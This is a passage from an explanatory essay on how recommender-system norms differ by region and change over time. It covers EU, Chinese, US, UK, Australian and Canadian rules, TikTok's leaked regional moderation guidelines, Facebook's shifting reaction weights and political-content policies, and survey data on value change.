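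These cases show what the Commission thinks the law requires, but it has yet to establish that view in a final decision or defend it in court. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, doubts that enforcement will be strong. She discusses how X users made at least 23,000 sexualised images of children with Grok in late 2025 and early 2026. She asks what people can expect with more contested kinds of harm if regulators can't enforce the Act effectively in this case. Almost nobody defends such images, but people disagree about how many sad videos a feed can show before it becomes harmful.

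### China's duty to promote mainstream values

China's rules on recommenders took effect on 1 March 2022. In the translation by Toner, Creemers and Webster (2022), in *Internet Information Service Algorithmic Recommendation Management Provisions*, several of them resemble European ones. Providers must explain the basic principles of their algorithms and avoid models that lead users into addiction. They also have to let users switch off personal recommendations. This duty has no size threshold, unlike Article 38 of the DSA, and users must also be able to delete the tags that a service uses to describe them. Article 12 encourages providers to remove duplicates and spread out similar items. (The translation has "de-weighting", but the Chinese term means removing duplicates.)

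Other duties have no European counterpart. Article 6 requires providers to "uphold mainstream value orientations" and spread "positive energy". Article 11 requires them to do so on front pages, in trending searches, in topic lists and in pop-up windows, and to have a mechanism for manual intervention. An engineer could comply by adding a positive term for approved content to a weighted score, or staff could place an item at the top of the list.

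"Mainstream" here refers to official values, not to what most people in China would say in a survey. Under Article 1, the rules are meant to advance the "Socialist core value view", an official list of 12 values that includes patriotism, harmony, freedom, equality and democracy. Many Europeans would accept most of these words but disagree about the norms that each one implies, which are lower in the values hierarchy. In China, the state has the final say on those norms.

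Before the 2022 rules, the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, published a draft in September 2019 that asked for recommenders to promote "mainstream values". The Star's *China's Internet regulator orders online AI algorithms to promote 'mainstream values'* (2019) described the draft as a sign that the Communist Party was turning to technology to strengthen ideological control. The South China Morning Post's *China's internet regulator orders online AI algorithms to promote 'mainstream values'* noted that it covered games and online shops as well as news and social media. When the regulator proposed the later rules, The Diplomat's *Understanding China's Draft Algorithm Regulations* (2021) welcomed their controls on user profiles and the behaviour of algorithms, but argued that the duty to promote mainstream values went too far.

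Article 14 forbids companies to manipulate trending lists in order to influence public opinion or evade supervision, yet Article 11 requires them to favour certain content in the same lists. Promoting an item can therefore be either prohibited or required, depending on who is intervening and whether the promotion serves the official view.

The rules set fines of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan (about $1,400 to $14,000) for some breaches, such as refusing to correct an addictive model. They leave breaches of the mainstream-values duties to other laws and regulations. The size of the fines matters less than it would in Europe, because the regulator can also order a service to suspend updates and launch campaigns against practices it dislikes.

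In a campaign that began in November 2024, the regulator told platforms to stop feeds from narrowing to a single subject, which is close to the Commission's concern about rabbit holes. In September 2025 it penalised Weibo, Kuaishou and Xiaohongshu, three large social platforms, for featuring celebrity gossip prominently in their trending lists. It also began a two-month campaign against posts that spread hostility or pessimism, including claims that hard work is useless. As a result, a graduate's honest complaint about the job market might lose its place in the feed, even if thousands of readers agree with it.

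### Curation as protected speech in the United States

The First Amendment to the US Constitution protects speech from government interference. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court extended this protection to much of what platforms do when they arrange posts. The case concerned laws that Texas and Florida passed in 2021 because their legislators believed platforms were suppressing conservatives. The Texas law barred large platforms from discriminating between posts by viewpoint.

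The majority reasoned that a platform expresses itself when it selects and orders other people's posts by its own standards, much as a newspaper editor does, and that a state may not override those choices to get the ideological balance it prefers. The value is free expression, including the operator's, and the norm is that the government should not edit the feed. The company can therefore keep ranking posts by its own norms.

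The Court sent both cases back without a final decision because the lower courts had not considered the full range of services that the laws covered. It also left open the status of feeds whose algorithms respond only to how users behave and apply none of the company's own standards. How a company describes its ranking therefore matters legally. A company that says it demotes posts it considers cruel resembles an editor, while one that says it merely predicts what each person will watch may have a weaker claim to protection.

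Treating recommendations as a platform's own speech can protect them, but it can also expose the platform to liability. In *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024), a federal appeals court heard the case of a ten-year-old girl who died after TikTok recommended videos of a choking "challenge". US law generally shields platforms from liability for what users post. The court held that this shield did not cover TikTok's recommendations, because they were the company's own speech.

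These decisions make it hard for an American legislature to impose a duty like China's mainstream-values rule on adults' feeds, or even to require political balance. States have had more success with laws about children, especially laws that restrict a technique rather than a viewpoint.

### Rules for children and teenagers

Governments that disagree about adults' feeds all claim to protect children. The norms they derive from that value differ a good deal.

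| Place | Norm | Change to a young person's feed |
|---|---|---|
| European Union | Platforms must give minors a high level of privacy, safety and security | Safer default settings and no advertisements that rely on profiling them |
| United Kingdom | Platforms should keep harmful content away from children | Since July 2025, riskier services have to filter such content out of recommendations |
| China | Services must not lead minors to addiction or unsafe imitation | A separate version of the service with suitable content |
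| California | A company should not use a child's data to build a feed unless a parent agrees | Posts from accounts the child follows, or results she searches for, instead of a personalised feed |
| New York | Much the same as in California | Much the same, starting 180 days after the attorney general's final rules |
| Australia | Children under 16 should not have social media accounts | Since 10 December 2025, no feed tied to an account |

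The British rule depends on classifiers that can recognise harmful posts, but California's law doesn't need them because it restricts personalisation whatever the posts contain. Under the California law, a 15-year-old who follows several accounts about extreme dieting could see all their posts in chronological order, but she would need her parents' consent for a personalised feed of chess videos.

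California's approach has done fairly well in court so far. In September 2025 a federal appeals court refused to block the law's restrictions on feeds, though it blocked a rule that hid the number of likes from minors by default. The court found that NetChoice, a trade association, could not bring claims that depended on how each company's algorithm works. Google, Meta and TikTok filed their own lawsuits that November. Until January 2027, the restrictions apply only if a company knows that a user is a minor. After that, companies have to make a reasonable effort to find out.

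In Australia, a company that fails to take reasonable steps to keep under-16s from holding accounts risks a fine of up to A$49.5 million. The country's online safety regulator said in January 2026 that platforms had removed or restricted about 4.7 million accounts. This figure doesn't measure how many children stopped using social media, since one child may have had several accounts and some will have opened new ones. Children can also watch YouTube without logging in, but they then lose both the recommendations and any parental controls tied to their accounts.

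All of these rules work better if the operator knows a user's age, but finding out may require sensitive data about everyone. Article 28 of the DSA tries to limit this by stating that its duties do not oblige platforms to process extra personal data to determine whether someone is a minor. China requires people to register with their real identity, which makes it easier to check their age but also reduces their anonymity.

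### Rules for films, series and music

Some governments regulate recommendations to protect national culture. They hold that people should be able to find works from their own country or region, even when foreign works have larger budgets and audiences. Laws can promote this norm at different stages of a recommender.

From 2026, Australian law requires streaming services with more than a million Australian subscribers to invest in new Australian programmes, at a rate of 10 per cent of their spending on programmes for Australia or 7.5 per cent of their Australian revenue. This adds Australian programmes to the pool that recommenders rank, but the law does not require services to recommend them.

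The EU's Audiovisual Media Services Directive, as revised in 2018, requires European works to make up at least 30 per cent of an on-demand service's catalogue and requires the service to give them prominence. The quota alone would achieve little, because a service with 10,000 titles could include 3,000 European ones and leave them all on the last page. The directive suggests ways to make European works prominent, such as a section on the home page or a share of the works shown in promotional banners, but it does not specify how high they must rank.

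Canada's Online Streaming Act (2023) lets the broadcasting regulator set conditions on the "discoverability" of Canadian programmes, including original works in French. The regulator may not require a particular algorithm or source code, so it can tell a service what result to aim for, but the service's engineers choose how to achieve it. A service might add a bonus to the scores of Canadian songs, reserve a row for them or re-rank each list until it contains enough of them.

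Opponents of the Canadian law argued that such measures could harm the artists they are meant to help. Suppose a service recommends a Quebec singer's song to thousands of Canadians who prefer other styles, and many skip it. If the recommender treats those skips as evidence of low quality, it may recommend the song less in France, where it would have found an audience. A recommender that learns from all its data together does face this risk, but engineers can reduce it by giving less weight to reactions to items that were included because of the law. They could also offer the song first to Canadians who already listen to similar music.

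### Local rules at TikTok

Companies also adapt feeds to regions when no law requires it. The best-known case became public through leaked documents. In September 2019, Alex Hern reported in *The Guardian* that TikTok had given its moderators a general set of rules, a stricter set for places it considered conservative, and rules for individual countries.

The rules for Turkey banned campaigning for gay rights and videos of same-sex couples holding hands or kissing, although homosexuality is legal there. Other leaked instructions, not limited to one country, restricted videos about subjects sensitive to the Chinese government, such as the 1989 killings around Tiananmen Square. Depending on the violation, moderators either deleted the video or left it visible only to the person who had posted it, who might never learn that nobody else could see it.

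TikTok replied that the documents were out of date. It said it had taken a blunt approach to avoiding conflict early on, had recognised this was wrong, and was giving more responsibility to local teams who understood each market.

It is unclear from the reply whether the Turkish rules reflected Turkish norms. Many people in Turkey disapprove of homosexuality, but others are in the couples whose videos disappeared, and TikTok had not publicly asked either group what the rule should be. The company seems to have guessed what would cause the least trouble with governments and conservative users, and applied that guess to everyone in the country. Local staff might have guessed better, but the rules would still have been secret.

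Some restrictions continued after the leak. In September 2020 the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, a think tank, found that TikTok was limiting searches for LGBT hashtags in several languages, including Russian and Arabic. TikTok said it had restricted some terms because of local laws and others because people mainly used them to look for pornography. A restriction by language can also affect people outside the countries whose laws prompted it, such as an Arabic speaker in Paris.

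TikTok has since published one set of guidelines for the whole world, whose principles include respect for local context, along with reports on government requests to remove content. But its recommender has become more regional. In January 2026 a joint venture in which ByteDance owns less than a fifth took over much of TikTok's American business. The company announced that the venture would retrain the recommender on American users' data and have authority over content moderation in the United States. Even if ranking gives each prediction the same weight everywhere, a model trained only on Americans' data may make different predictions, so American feeds could come to differ from others without anyone writing a local rule.

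### One set of weights everywhere

A company can instead use the same rules and weights in every country. This is cheaper, and it gives the company a principled reason to refuse when a government asks it to hide the opposition's posts. It also treats users equally in an obvious sense, but they may still be treated differently in practice, because the weights multiply predictions that may be more accurate in some languages than others.

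Suppose the ranking score subtracts 10 times the probability that a post incites violence. Two posts make the same threat, one in English and the other in Amharic, the most widely used language in Ethiopia. The classifier was trained on many English examples and gives the first post a probability of 0.9, so it loses 9 points. It was trained on few Amharic examples and gives the second post 0.2, so it loses 2. The same rule applies to both posts, but it protects Ethiopians much less. To treat the posts equally, the company would have to make the classifier more accurate in Amharic. Raising the Amharic weight to 45 would produce the same penalty in this case, but it would also increase the penalty on harmless Amharic posts that the classifier mistakes for incitement.

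Such gaps reflect how companies allocate resources. According to internal Facebook documents that reached the press in 2021, 87 per cent of the company's budget for classifying misinformation went to the United States, which had about a tenth of its daily users. Facebook replied that the figures left out its third-party fact-checkers, most of whom worked outside the United States.

A global weight can also have local effects that its designers did not foresee. In 2018 Facebook changed its ranking to favour posts that started conversations. According to documents published by *The Wall Street Journal* in 2021, staff of a Polish political party told Facebook researchers that the change had led them to increase the share of their posts that were negative from half to about 80 per cent. This is one party's estimate, and parties have other reasons to attack each other. Still, it suggests that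 a weight chosen with friends and relatives in mind could affect election campaigns in Poland.

### Whether European law exports European norms

Regional laws can also affect people outside their region. One deliberately provocative statement at the 2024 NORMalize workshop was that governments should go no further than non-binding guidelines for recommenders. The organisers supported it by arguing that laws such as the DSA embody European norms and now impose them on the rest of the world. Starke and colleagues report that participants nevertheless tended to favour more regulation. The participants saw no evidence yet that regulation hinders innovation, though they thought laws had to be clear and well structured to work.

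The DSA covers services offered to people in the EU, and the risks that platforms must assess are risks in the EU, so the law does not itself apply to a user in Nairobi. European norms spread further only if a company finds it simpler to change its product everywhere, or if other countries copy the law. A company can also confine a change to one region, as TikTok did when it offered European users a feed without profiling.

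The US government makes a related complaint, that European rules restrict Americans' speech. In December 2025 it barred Thierry Breton, a former EU commissioner who had championed the DSA, from entering the country.

Without regulation, a feed still exports the norms of the company that runs it. An unregulated feed in Nairobi has ranking weights, and someone in California or Beijing probably chose them. Kenyans would therefore still be subject to foreign norms if Europe stopped legislating. This does not show that European norms suit Kenya, and Kenyans chose neither the European Parliament nor TikTok's managers.

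How serious the export is depends on what a law requires. A law that requires platforms to explain their ranking and let users refuse profiling leaves most of the feed's content open, so Kenyans could use the same option for quite different purposes. Such a law still reflects a view about individual control that not everyone shares. Banning viewing time as a ranking signal would go further, because it would change what people see by default. Requiring platforms to promote one state's mainstream values worldwide would go furthest. The objection therefore has some force against the Commission's requests about TikTok's feed, if TikTok were to apply them globally, but much less against Article 27.

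Kenya could also pass its own law. But a company may withdraw a feature from a small market rather than redesign it, and the threat of fines is weaker where the company earns little. Smaller countries could gain bargaining power by legislating together, as EU members do.

### Deciding which region a user belongs to

Any regional rule requires the operator to assign users to regions. Operators have several signals, and each can be wrong in its own way.

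| Signal | What it indicates best | A typical error |
|---|---|---|
| Internet (IP) address | Where the connection seems to come from | A virtual private network (VPN) makes a user in Leeds appear to be in Oslo |
| Satellite positioning | Where the device is now | A tourist gets the local rules for a week |
| SIM card or phone number | Where the person took out a phone contract | A migrant keeps her old number for years |
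| App store or billing country | Where the account is registered | A family shares a relative's foreign account |
| Country stated in the profile | Where the person says she belongs | She chose it at random or never updated it |
| Language of the device or posts | What she can read | A Spanish speaker in Texas gets news from Madrid |

Combining signals about a user's region helps when most of them agree, but they are most likely to conflict for migrants, travellers, people in border towns and speakers of minority languages. Regional norms are also most complicated for these groups, and an operator can report high overall accuracy while assigning many of them to the wrong region.

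Errors in locating users can also distort what a system learns about taste in a small country. Suppose an app has 50 million users in a large country and 1 million in its small neighbour. The system correctly places 95 per cent of the small country's users, or 950,000 people. It wrongly places only 1 per cent of the large country's users in the small one, but that is 500,000 people. About a third of the 1.45 million users it assigns to the small country therefore live in the large one. If the operator learns local taste from this group's clicks, the small country's list of popular videos will partly reflect its neighbour's taste.

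The best signal for deciding which regional norms apply to a user depends on the rule. Legal bans mostly depend on territory, while what counts as an insult depends on language. For local election news, the operator should ask people which place they want to follow, since a student abroad may still vote at home. An operator that applies a single stored "region" to everything a user sees will get some of these cases wrong, even if the location is correct.

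An operator also has to decide which region's rules apply when a post crosses a border. If a law forbids people in one country to see a post, the operator can hide it from viewers there and leave it up elsewhere. TikTok's old practice of making a video visible only to its creator removed the video from every other viewer's feed, whatever country they were in. Someone in Berlin could therefore be unable to see a Turkish couple's video because a moderator had applied a rule written for Turkey.

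Mistakes about a user's location may not be equally harmful. If the system wrongly treats a user in Germany as being in a stricter country, she loses access to lawful posts and may not notice. If it wrongly treats a user in the stricter country as being in Germany, the operator may break the stricter country's law, so a company that fears fines will prefer the first mistake.

Letting people see and correct their assigned region would reduce these errors. Article 27 of the DSA may already require part of this. Freshfields gives geographical location as an example of a parameter whose importance a platform might have to explain. Correction works well for news and language but less well for legal rules, which some people want to escape. When Britain's child-safety rules took effect in July 2025, Proton, a VPN company, reported that hourly sign-ups in the country had risen by more than 1,400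 per cent. Some of these users were presumably adults who did not want to prove their age, and others may have been the children the rules were meant to protect. If either group connects through a VPN server in Norway, a platform that sees only the IP address can't distinguish them from people who are there.

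## How norms for recommenders change over time

An operator that knows where a user lives may still apply norms that people there have revised. Facebook had different rules in 2017, 2021 and 2025 about how much angry and political content to show the same user in Leeds. Only some rule changes happen because people change their minds about what a feed should do.

Value change is a change over time in which values matter, how much they matter, what they mean or what they require. Van Der Weij, Steinert and colleagues (2023), in *Value Change and Technological Design*, distinguish it from value conflict, in which a design cannot fully serve two values at once. For example, a designer deciding how to treat a post that mixes a political opinion with an insult has to weigh free expression against protection from abuse. If people go on accepting the same trade-off for ten years, there has been a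 conflict but no value change. A single survey can reveal a conflict, but detecting a change takes at least two, conducted at different times. Van de Poel (2022), in *Understanding value change*, stresses that showing that values have changed does not show that the change is an improvement.

### Five kinds of value change

Van de Poel proposed a classification of value changes in *Design for value change* (2018) because people who design for values had paid little attention to how those values change once a system is in use. Van Der Weij and colleagues describe five kinds of value change, mostly with examples from physical technologies, but all five also occur in recommenders.

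New values can emerge in the design of a technology. Sustainability, for example, became a core value in energy technology only with the move away from fossil fuels. For recommenders, the best candidate for a new value is human authorship. Listeners had little reason to ask whether a person had made a song until software could produce a passable one in seconds, and some now care a good deal. This might only be the old value of honesty in a new setting. Van de Poel notes that in Schwartz's theory no new basic values can arise, because the existing ones meet permanent human needs. Either way, the engineer has to deal with a recommender that has no classifier for synthetic songs and no rule for handling them.

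**An existing value becomes relevant to the technology.** Engineers designed wind turbines for sustainability, and health became a consideration after studies linked turbine noise to problems among people living nearby. Similarly, many people first thought that social media platforms such as Twitter and Facebook should be left largely unregulated for the sake of free speech, but began to ask for truth as well after false news spread there. Van Der Weij and colleagues describe truth as a new value in this case, but people valued truth long before Facebook, so it seems to fit better as an existing value that became relevant.

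Priorities among values shift over time. Car designers at first concentrated on protecting drivers and passengers, then gave more weight to cyclists and pedestrians. *Understanding Technology-Induced Value Change* (van de Poel and Kudina, 2022) cites research suggesting that health and safety became more important relative to values such as privacy and democracy early in the COVID-19 pandemic, and that part of this shift later reversed. In a health feed, where safety may conflict with the freedom to read dissenting opinions, a heavy penalty on doubtful medical advice would therefore have suited public priorities better in April 2020 than a year earlier.

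**The meaning of a value changes.** People once thought of privacy mainly in terms of space, such as a room of one's own, and now more often think of it in terms of data. The meaning can also change among the users of a single service. Suppose a film service's users take privacy to mean that nobody else sees what they watch. The service can meet this standard by securing its database. If users later take privacy to include not being profiled, they'll object to the recommender itself, however secure the database is.

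**The specification of a value can change** even if its meaning and priority stay the same. When the European Union outlawed battery cages for hens, for example, animal welfare came to require different housing. Facebook made a change of this kind in 2020. It wanted its ranking to favour conversation, but a comment consisting of a single full stop counted for as much as 15 likes, according to *Five points for anger, one for a ‘like’* (Merrill and Oremus, 2021), and people posted such comments to push items up the feed. Facebook kept the goal but stopped counting single-character comments.

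The boundaries between kinds of change are not sharp. Van Der Weij and colleagues acknowledge that the car example could also be a new specification of safety, one that includes bystanders. The classification is still useful because, as with differences between societies, engineers can tell from the kind of change which part of the system they need to work on.

### Why values change

Van de Poel and Kudina explain value change with ideas from the American pragmatist philosopher John Dewey. They treat values as "evaluative devices", or tools for judging situations. People carry these tools over from earlier experience, share them to some extent, and revise them when they no longer help with the situations at hand.

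1. A technology creates what Dewey called an indeterminate situation, in which people feel that something is wrong but can't yet say what.
2. This immediate reaction is in tension with the values they would normally apply.
3. They investigate, trying out existing values as hypotheses and reinterpreting them as they go.
4. They reach a judgement and act on it. If the unease remains, they start again.
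5. If many people reach similar judgements in similar situations, the new or revised value becomes part of what the society shares.

Ideas of privacy began to change soon after Google Glass, a pair of spectacles with a camera, appeared in 2013. Google understood privacy as the wearer's control over her own data. This didn't protect the people around her, who could not tell whether she was filming them at dinner or in a changing room, so they developed other conceptions of privacy that covered people in their position. Van de Poel and Kudina call this "value dynamism" when the new interpretation applies only to the case that prompted it, and "value adaptation" if it carries over to other cases.

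The right to be forgotten is an example of adaptation. The early internet encouraged the idea that everything should be remembered. Then people lost jobs over old photographs or found that the first search result for their name was a sentence they had served long ago. After many separate disputes, a European court ruling in 2014 let people demand the removal of some of this material. In "value emergence", people feel an unease that no existing value resolves, and they articulate a new one. Sustainability is an example. The term dates from 1713, when it concerned German forests, but it became a worldwide standard only after industrial damage had made similar problems familiar almost everywhere.

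The same steps fit the dispute about addictive feeds. A person notices that she has spent an hour on videos she would not have chosen. Nobody made her watch, so nothing is wrong by the standard of free choice, yet she is uneasy. She and others try describing the problem as wasted time, manipulation or addiction. European and Chinese regulators now describe it as addiction, though it's too early to say whether most users do.

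On this account, technology changes values indirectly. It creates a situation, and people's interpretation of that situation can change their values, which helps explain why one invention can lead to different norms in different places. The three categories can overlap. Van de Poel and Kudina concede that the right to be forgotten could fit any of them, partly because a British law of 1974 already let some criminal convictions lapse from the record. Their account also concerns changes that people reach through inquiry, but a company can rewrite a ranking rule without any inquiry by its users.

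A new rule is weak evidence of a new norm. A company may change its rules because the public's norms have changed, because it has learned more about what its system does, or because its interests or political setting have changed. Only the first is plainly a change of norms. New knowledge is an intermediate case, because it can make an old value relevant to a feed without changing people's standards.

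### Facebook's weight for anger

In 2017 Facebook was worried that people were posting and talking to each other less. It had recently added five emoji reactions to the like button, and it counted each reaction as five likes in the ranking score. It reasoned that a reaction takes slightly more effort than a like and so indicates a stronger impression. Merrill and Oremus used internal documents to reconstruct what followed for *The Washington Post*.

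The last column below shows how the changes would affect the score of a hypothetical post predicted to draw 30 "angry" reactions and nothing else. For comparison, a post predicted to draw 100 likes scores 100 throughout.

| Date | Weight of "angry" | Weight of "love" | Score of the angry post |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 5 | 5 | 150 |
| 2018 | 4 | 4 | 120 |
| 2020, first cut | 1.5 | 1.5 | 45 |
| September 2020 | 0 | 2 | 0 |

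Staff had suspected early on that the weight would favour controversial posts and let in more spam and clickbait. In 2019 the company's data scientists found that angry reactions were much more frequent on low-quality news, toxic posts and misinformation about politics and health. Employees proposed lowering the weight that year, but the company rejected a worldwide change at the last minute. One staff member later attributed the decision to a cautious reluctance to rank one emotion above another. Another had pointed out that posts that make people angry might be essential to protests against corrupt regimes.

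Further research showed that users consistently disliked receiving angry reactions to their own posts, and in 2020 Facebook made both cuts. Once the angry reaction's weight was zero, people saw less misinformation and less graphic violence, and their activity on Facebook did not fall. A spokesperson said in October 2021 that the weight was still zero. Facebook does not publish its weights, so outsiders cannot check whether it has changed since.

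Techdirt's *Let Me Rewrite That For You* objected that the *Post* focused on anger when the extra weight had applied to all five reactions. This is a fair correction to the idea that Facebook set out to reward anger. According to a 2020 document, people clicked "love" about 11 billion times a week and "angry" 429 million times, so the boost went to "love" about 25 times as often. But these totals don't show the damage, which was concentrated in posts that drew mostly anger.

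In this case, the main change was in what the company knew. It learned that a weight chosen to encourage conversation was also spreading material that people already objected to. Nothing in the documents suggests that the public approved of misinformation in 2017 and had turned against it by 2020. The company's interests also mattered. It kept the weight for more than a year after its own scientists had identified the problem, and might have kept it longer if cutting it had made people use Facebook less.

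Other weights changed in the same way. Facebook wanted people to broadcast live video, so it multiplied the weight of live videos by up to 600, which helped several poor-quality videos spread extremely fast. After the riot at the US Capitol on 6 January 2021, the company capped the multiplier at 60. Penalties could also fail because scores varied so widely. An average post scored a few hundred points while a few reached a billion, so halving the score of one of those posts still left it at the top of the feed (Nieman Lab, 2021).

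### Political content, reduced and restored

Facebook began reducing political content in February 2021, a month after the US Capitol riot. In *Political Content in Feeds*, a company notice that Facebook kept updating for four years, Stepanov and Gupta (2021) attributed the change to feedback that people did not want politics to take over their feeds. Political posts made up only about 3 per cent of what Americans saw. Facebook first tested the reduction on a small share of users in Canada, Brazil and Indonesia, then in the United States.

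By August 2021, Facebook's engineers had developed a way to rank political posts that put less weight on the predicted chance of a comment or share and more on the predicted chance of a complaint. In surveys, people in the tests said they saw less content that they did not find valuable, and Facebook applied the change worldwide in July 2022. According to The Washington Times (2023), which relayed a *Wall Street Journal* report on internal documents, the company had also tried a harsher change, heavily demoting all content on "sensitive" topics. Views of news publishers fell, complaints about misinformation rose, and an internal analysis found the drawbacks too great.

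In early 2024 Meta, Facebook's parent company, went further and stopped proactively recommending political posts from accounts users did not follow. It reversed course on 7 January 2025. According to The Star's *Meta to phase back in political content on Facebook, Instagram, Threads* (2025), Meta promised a "more personalized approach" with more political recommendations. One of Facebook's settings reflects the reversal. In September 2024 users could switch it from the default to get more politics, but by May 2025 switching it gave them less. The most recent version of Meta's *Our Approach to Political Content*, updated in September 2025, says the company will treat political posts more like any others.

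Meta cited users' wishes both when it reduced political content and when it brought it back. In 2021 it said users wanted less politics, and in 2025 its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote, "We're getting feedback that people want to see this content again" (quoted in Daring Fireball, 2025). Both claims may be true, since interest in politics rises and falls, but they concern preferences rather than norms, and Meta published no series of surveys that would let anyone check them. *Meta is rolling back hate speech rules along with fact-checking* (Ortutay, 2025) reports that Zuckerberg also gave a political reason, calling "recent elections" a catalyst for the wider overhaul announced the same day, two weeks before Donald Trump returned to the presidency.

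Meta's overhaul ended its use of professional fact-checkers in the United States and loosened its rules on hate speech. Platformer's *Meta just flipped the switch that prevents misinformation from spreading* reports that the company was also abandoning many of its demotions because, it said, its systems demoted too much content that only might break the rules. In support, Meta estimated that 10 to 20 per cent of its removals in December 2024 may have been mistakes. Daring Fireball complained that the company gave no examples.

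Evidence on public norms is better for false information than for the amount of politics in a feed, but it does not show that Meta was following those norms. Pew Research Center's *Support dips for U.S. government, tech companies restricting false or violent online* (2025) reports that 60 per cent of Americans, surveyed about seven weeks after the announcement, wanted technology companies to restrict false information even if this limited freedom of information. That majority was five points smaller than in 2023. Meta also kept its fact-checkers outside the United States. Japan Today's *Threats to U.S. lawmakers spiked after Meta eased moderation* (2026), a report by the news agency AFP, which itself works for the fact-checking programme, says that AFP still checks posts in 26 languages. Because Meta limited the change to the United States, where the government had just changed, it looks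 more like a response to politics than to a new norm.

The same article covers a study by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaigning non-profit, of nearly eight million Facebook comments aimed at 100 members of Congress in the six months before and after the change. Violent threats quadrupled and harassment more than doubled. This comparison cannot separate the effect of looser rules from that of a more hostile political year. Meta replied that the prevalence of hateful conduct on its platforms did not increase in 2025. But it had narrowed its definition of hateful conduct in January, so content banned under the old rules could have become more common without raising Meta's figure.

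### Pandemic rules and their withdrawal

Twitter, Facebook and YouTube introduced rules on pandemic misinformation in 2020 and later withdrew them, for different reasons. The rules worked mostly by removing posts from the pool that a recommender ranks.

In February 2021 Facebook began removing claims that people had made the virus that causes COVID-19. It stopped in May, less than four months later, as scientists and the US government were taking the possibility of a laboratory accident more seriously. The rule changed because the company had become less sure that the claims were false, not because users had become more tolerant of falsehood.

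Twitter suspended more than 11,000 accounts under its COVID-19 misinformation rules, then stopped enforcing them in November 2022, within a month of Elon Musk buying the company. The change of owner is the obvious explanation. In July 2022 Meta asked its Oversight Board, an outside body that reviews its moderation decisions, whether its own COVID-19 rules were still needed. In June 2023 it ended them in countries that no longer had an official emergency, including the United States. YouTube retired the last of its separate COVID-19 rules in December 2024. In September 2025 its parent company told a congressional committee that creators could apply to return if YouTube had banned them for breaking rules that were no longer in force.

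Meta's decision in 2023 shows how a rule can change while the norm behind it stays the same. Many people think a platform should remove dangerous medical claims in an emergency and tolerate more argument at other times. Someone with this view would have supported both the rule in 2021 and its repeal in 2023. The temporary shift towards health and safety that van de Poel and Kudina mention may partly have been a change in rules rather than in norms. Politics also played a part. In August 2024 Zuckerberg wrote to the same committee that the Biden administration had pressed Meta to remove pandemic content, and that he regretted not resisting more openly.

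### AI-generated content without a settled norm

Generative AI has created what Dewey would have called an indeterminate situation for feeds. By 2025 many people were uneasy about synthetic songs, pictures and videos, but for different reasons. Some felt deceived, some thought the material was poor, and others objected that it took income from human artists. Each complaint needs a different rule. Labels address deception and quality scores address poor material, but only favoring human work helps the artists.

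Within a year, companies adopted different policies on AI-generated content. The music service Deezer began labelling fully AI-generated songs and leaving them out of its recommendations, although listeners could still search for them. In September 2025 Meta launched Vibes, a feed of AI-generated videos. In October Pinterest began letting users choose to see fewer AI-generated images, and in November TikTok announced a slider for seeing more or less AI-generated content. YouTube's chief executive said in January 2026 that the company would extend its systems against spam and clickbait to low-quality AI videos, targeting them for their quality rather than for being AI-generated.

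Such different answers suggest that the companies don't yet share a norm. They also have different interests. Meta develops tools for making AI videos, while Deezer has said that most plays of fully AI-generated songs on its service came from bots that people used to collect royalties fraudulently. People's existing objection to fraud is enough to justify keeping those songs out of recommendations. If listeners still wanted them left out after the fraud had stopped, that would be better evidence that human authorship had become a value in its own right.

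### How fast norms change

Repeated surveys are the best way to check whether public opinion has changed. Since 2018, Pew Research Center has asked Americans whether the government or technology companies should restrict false information online, even if this limits freedom of information. Support for government action rose from 39 per cent in 2018 to 48 per cent in 2021 (Pew Research Center, 2021) and 55 per cent in 2023, then fell.

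| What Americans were asked to support | Change in support | Points per year |
|---|---|---|
| Government restricts false information | 39% (2018) to 55% (2023) | +3.2 |
| The same | 55% (2023) to 51% (2025) | −2.0 |
| Companies restrict false information | 56% (2018) to 65% (2023) | +1.8 |
| The same | 65% (2023) to 60% (2025) | −2.5 |
| Government restricts extremely violent content | 60% (2023) to 52% (2025) | −4.0 |
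| Companies restrict extremely violent content | 71% (2023) to 58% (2025) | −6.5 |
| Companies verify users' ages | 71% (2023) to 78% (2026) | +2.3 |
| Companies require parental consent for minors | 81% (2023) to 85% (2026) | +1.3 |

Some of these shifts are probably not changes in norms. Democrats' support for government restrictions on false information was highest in the two surveys taken while Joe Biden was president and lowest in the two taken under Trump, and it fell from 70 to 58 per cent between 2023 and 2025. People can support restrictions by a government they trust and oppose them by one they distrust without changing their view of false information. The question about companies avoids part of this problem, but Democrats' support fell there too, from 81 to 73 per cent.

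The fall in support for companies restricting violent content is more interesting because it occurred in both parties, from 83 to 65 per cent among Democrats and from 61 to 51 per cent among Republicans. This may be a real change in what Americans think platforms should do. But Pew has only two readings on violent content, and support for restricting false information rose for five years before it fell.

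Support for age checks rose by seven points, and most of that rise seems to have come from people who had been unsure. The unsure share fell from 18 to 12 per cent, while opposition fell only from 11 to 10 per cent. Opinion is less settled on banning under-16s from social media altogether, a stronger measure that nearly six in ten would support (Pew Research Center, 2026).

The deeper values that the World Values Survey tracks are thought to change much more slowly. Inglehart held that people form their values mainly before adulthood and change them little afterwards, so a society changes as younger generations replace older ones. Suppose 70 per cent of people reaching adulthood put self-expression above security, compared with 30 per cent of those who die, and that adult life lasts about 60 years. Roughly one adult in 60 is replaced each year, so the national share rises by about 0.7 percentage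 points a year (40 ÷ 60). The full shift would take about 60 years, within the 50 to 100 years that the social psychologist Geert Hofstede thought cultural change usually needs.

Van de Poel, however, cites studies in which people's values shifted after migration, terrorist attacks, the financial crisis or the pandemic. Inglehart accepted that events such as recessions could have short-term effects, but expected these to cancel out while generational change accumulates. Pew's figures on false information partly fit that expectation. Support for restrictions by companies rose and fell by about two points a year, but gained only four points in total between 2018 and 2025, or 0.6 a year. Support for government restrictions, however, gained 12 points, or 1.7 a year, which is faster than generational replacement would produce in the example.

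The two kinds of survey also measure different levels of the values hierarchy. A person can value free expression as much as ever and still change her mind about what a platform should do with violent videos, so norms and specifications can change within a few years while the values above them barely change.

A norm can also change faster than people's private opinions. Van de Poel describes what the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri calls pluralistic ignorance, in which most people dislike a norm but follow it because each believes the others approve of it. For example, members of an online forum might mock every newcomer. Most find this unpleasant, but they join in or press "like" because they think it is expected of them. If a few respected members objected and the others discovered that most of them agreed, the mockery could stop within weeks. Until then, a recommender that learns from likes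 would count those likes as approval.

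## How encoded values fall out of date

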